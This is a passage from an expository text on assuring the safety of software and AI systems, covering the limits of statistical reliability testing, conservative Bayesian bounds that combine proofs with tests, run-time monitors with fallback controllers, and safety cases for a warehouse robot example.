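Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate the time needed to test a requirement ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000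 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough, because the frequent ones show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures 3.6 times as long. Some large systems contained many faults that each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out statistically is to start a long test again.

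Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Fast tests of an AI system that approves one large order a month would need a simulator, because a tester cannot wait to see what each order does in the world. The result would then depend on whether the simulator is right.

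As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Combining a proof with tests

An engineer with no prior knowledge of a system might treat every failure rate as equally plausible. After a year without failure, she would give the system only about even odds of another failure-free year. With a proof she knows more, but usually not enough to write down a complete prior.

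*Conservative Bayesian inference* is designed for her situation. She states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method computes the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with them would give. It is related to the contaminated priors discussed earlier, but she does not have to specify a main prior in full.

Suppose she is 99% sure that the proof's assumptions are true, in which case the chance of harm per use is at most one in a million. She has no opinion about how likely harm is if they are false. Before any tests, the worst prior treats harm as certain in that remaining 1%, so her bound on the chance of harm per use is about 1%. This is the cautious version of the discount formula.

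A system that always did harm would not survive its first test. After n harmless uses, the worst prior instead puts the 1% on some rate r that is high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped notice, roughly one in n. With y = 0.000001, the bound on the chance of harm at the next use is the largest value, over all r above y, of

*[ 0.99·y·(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.01·r·(1 − r)ⁿ ] / [ 0.99·(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.01·(1 − r)ⁿ ].*

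| Harmless uses | Chance of harm at the next use, all rates equally plausible at first | Upper bound, 99% sure of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 9,800 in a million | 38 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 in a million | 4.7 in a million |
| 10,000 | 100 in a million | 1.4 in a million |

The proof and the tests together achieve far more than either does alone. The result is also not very sensitive to her 99% confidence in the assumptions. If she is only 90% sure of them, the bound after 10,000 uses rises from 1.4 to 4.9 in a million.

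All of this assumes that every use carries the same risk, in testing and in deployment. The bound therefore stays at 1% for a failure that occurs only in deployment, as it did with contaminated priors. Littlewood and Strigini stress the same condition for ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly between sites.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A run-time monitor of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can reduce the second term of the discount formula. Suppose that it detects a false assumption in time with probability d, and that a fallback controller then prevents the harm with probability f. The second term shrinks to

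*P(harm | not A)·P(not A)·(1 − d·f).*

If d and f are both 90%, the risk in the first example falls from 101 in a million to 20. To reach 2 in a million, both would have to be about 99.5%. Here f is the fallback's success rate when something has already gone wrong, which may be much lower than in ordinary tests.

A monitor is useful only if a warning sign appears early enough for the fallback to work. The worker who sprints at the robot from close by gives too little warning. The drone in the SafeOpt examples may crash before there is any other clear sign that the norm bound is false.

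Other failures leave no sign. Fisher and colleagues mention Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers copy secret keys without leaving a trace. A monitor looking for traces of theft would have reported no problem.

A monitor may depend on the same assumption whose failure it is supposed to catch. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, and its designers believe its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At that rate it would stop within 10 metres, so they set the monitor to brake when an obstacle is 10 metres away. If the brakes slow it by only 4 metres per second every second, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. A monitor that compared the actual braking with the prediction would detect the error, but only after the vehicle had started braking.

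HACMS included a monitor of this general kind, a geofence that overrides the aircraft's other software to keep it inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that researchers proved the helicopter's version correct. The geofencing violation in Draper Laboratory's report shows that even a safeguard meant to contain other failures needs the right specification.

Engineers can also reduce the harm that follows from a false assumption. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can determine accurately. A light, padded robot does less damage than a heavy one when it bumps into a running worker, however fast workers can run. In HACMS, engineers divided the on-board computer into sections, so the camera software could fail completely without endangering the flight.

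### Stating confidence in each assumption

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that high confidence in a system requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. For a guaranteed-safe system, such a case could state how likely each assumption is to be false and how likely harm is if it is. Here is an invented example for the first year of the warehouse robot:

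| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Chance of harm if it is false | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in a million |
| The brakes are as strong as the model says | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 in a million |
| No worker exceeds 1.5 metres per second | 10% | 1% | 1,000 in a million |

If each chance of harm allows for the other assumptions also being false, the contributions add up to an upper limit on the extra risk, whether or not the assumptions are independent. Here the limit is about 1,100 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the assumption about the workers' speed, so a better proof checker would make no noticeable difference.

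The more assumptions a guarantee rests on, the more confident its developers must be in each one. If it depends on ten assumptions and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true may be as low as 90%. To be sure that chance is at least 99%, the developers need 99.9% confidence in each assumption. Few people can reliably tell 99% from 99.9% when they judge a model of human behaviour.

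A second safety argument can reduce this burden if it does not need the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for including such backup arguments. The first argument is that any black holes the collider made would decay quickly. If they did not, known physics suggests that similar black holes from cosmic rays would become trapped in the Earth, which has survived. If that is wrong too, the continued existence of certain dense stars shows that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

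If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5%, which is fifty times higher. A proof and a set of tests that rely on the same simulator share an assumption in this way, so they are not independent in any useful sense. Butler and Finelli consider the assumption of independence the weak point of systems that run several separately written programs side by side, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at the required level. The evidence on how often such programs fail independently is mixed. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake, but they cite an earlier experiment in which separately written programs shared many errors.

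The figures in a safety case are still judgements, and the people who make them often want the system approved. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. In the warehouse, the second team might ask for a month of camera recordings. If these show somebody running every week, the 10% in the table becomes 100%, and the limit on the extra risk rises from about 0.1% to 1%.
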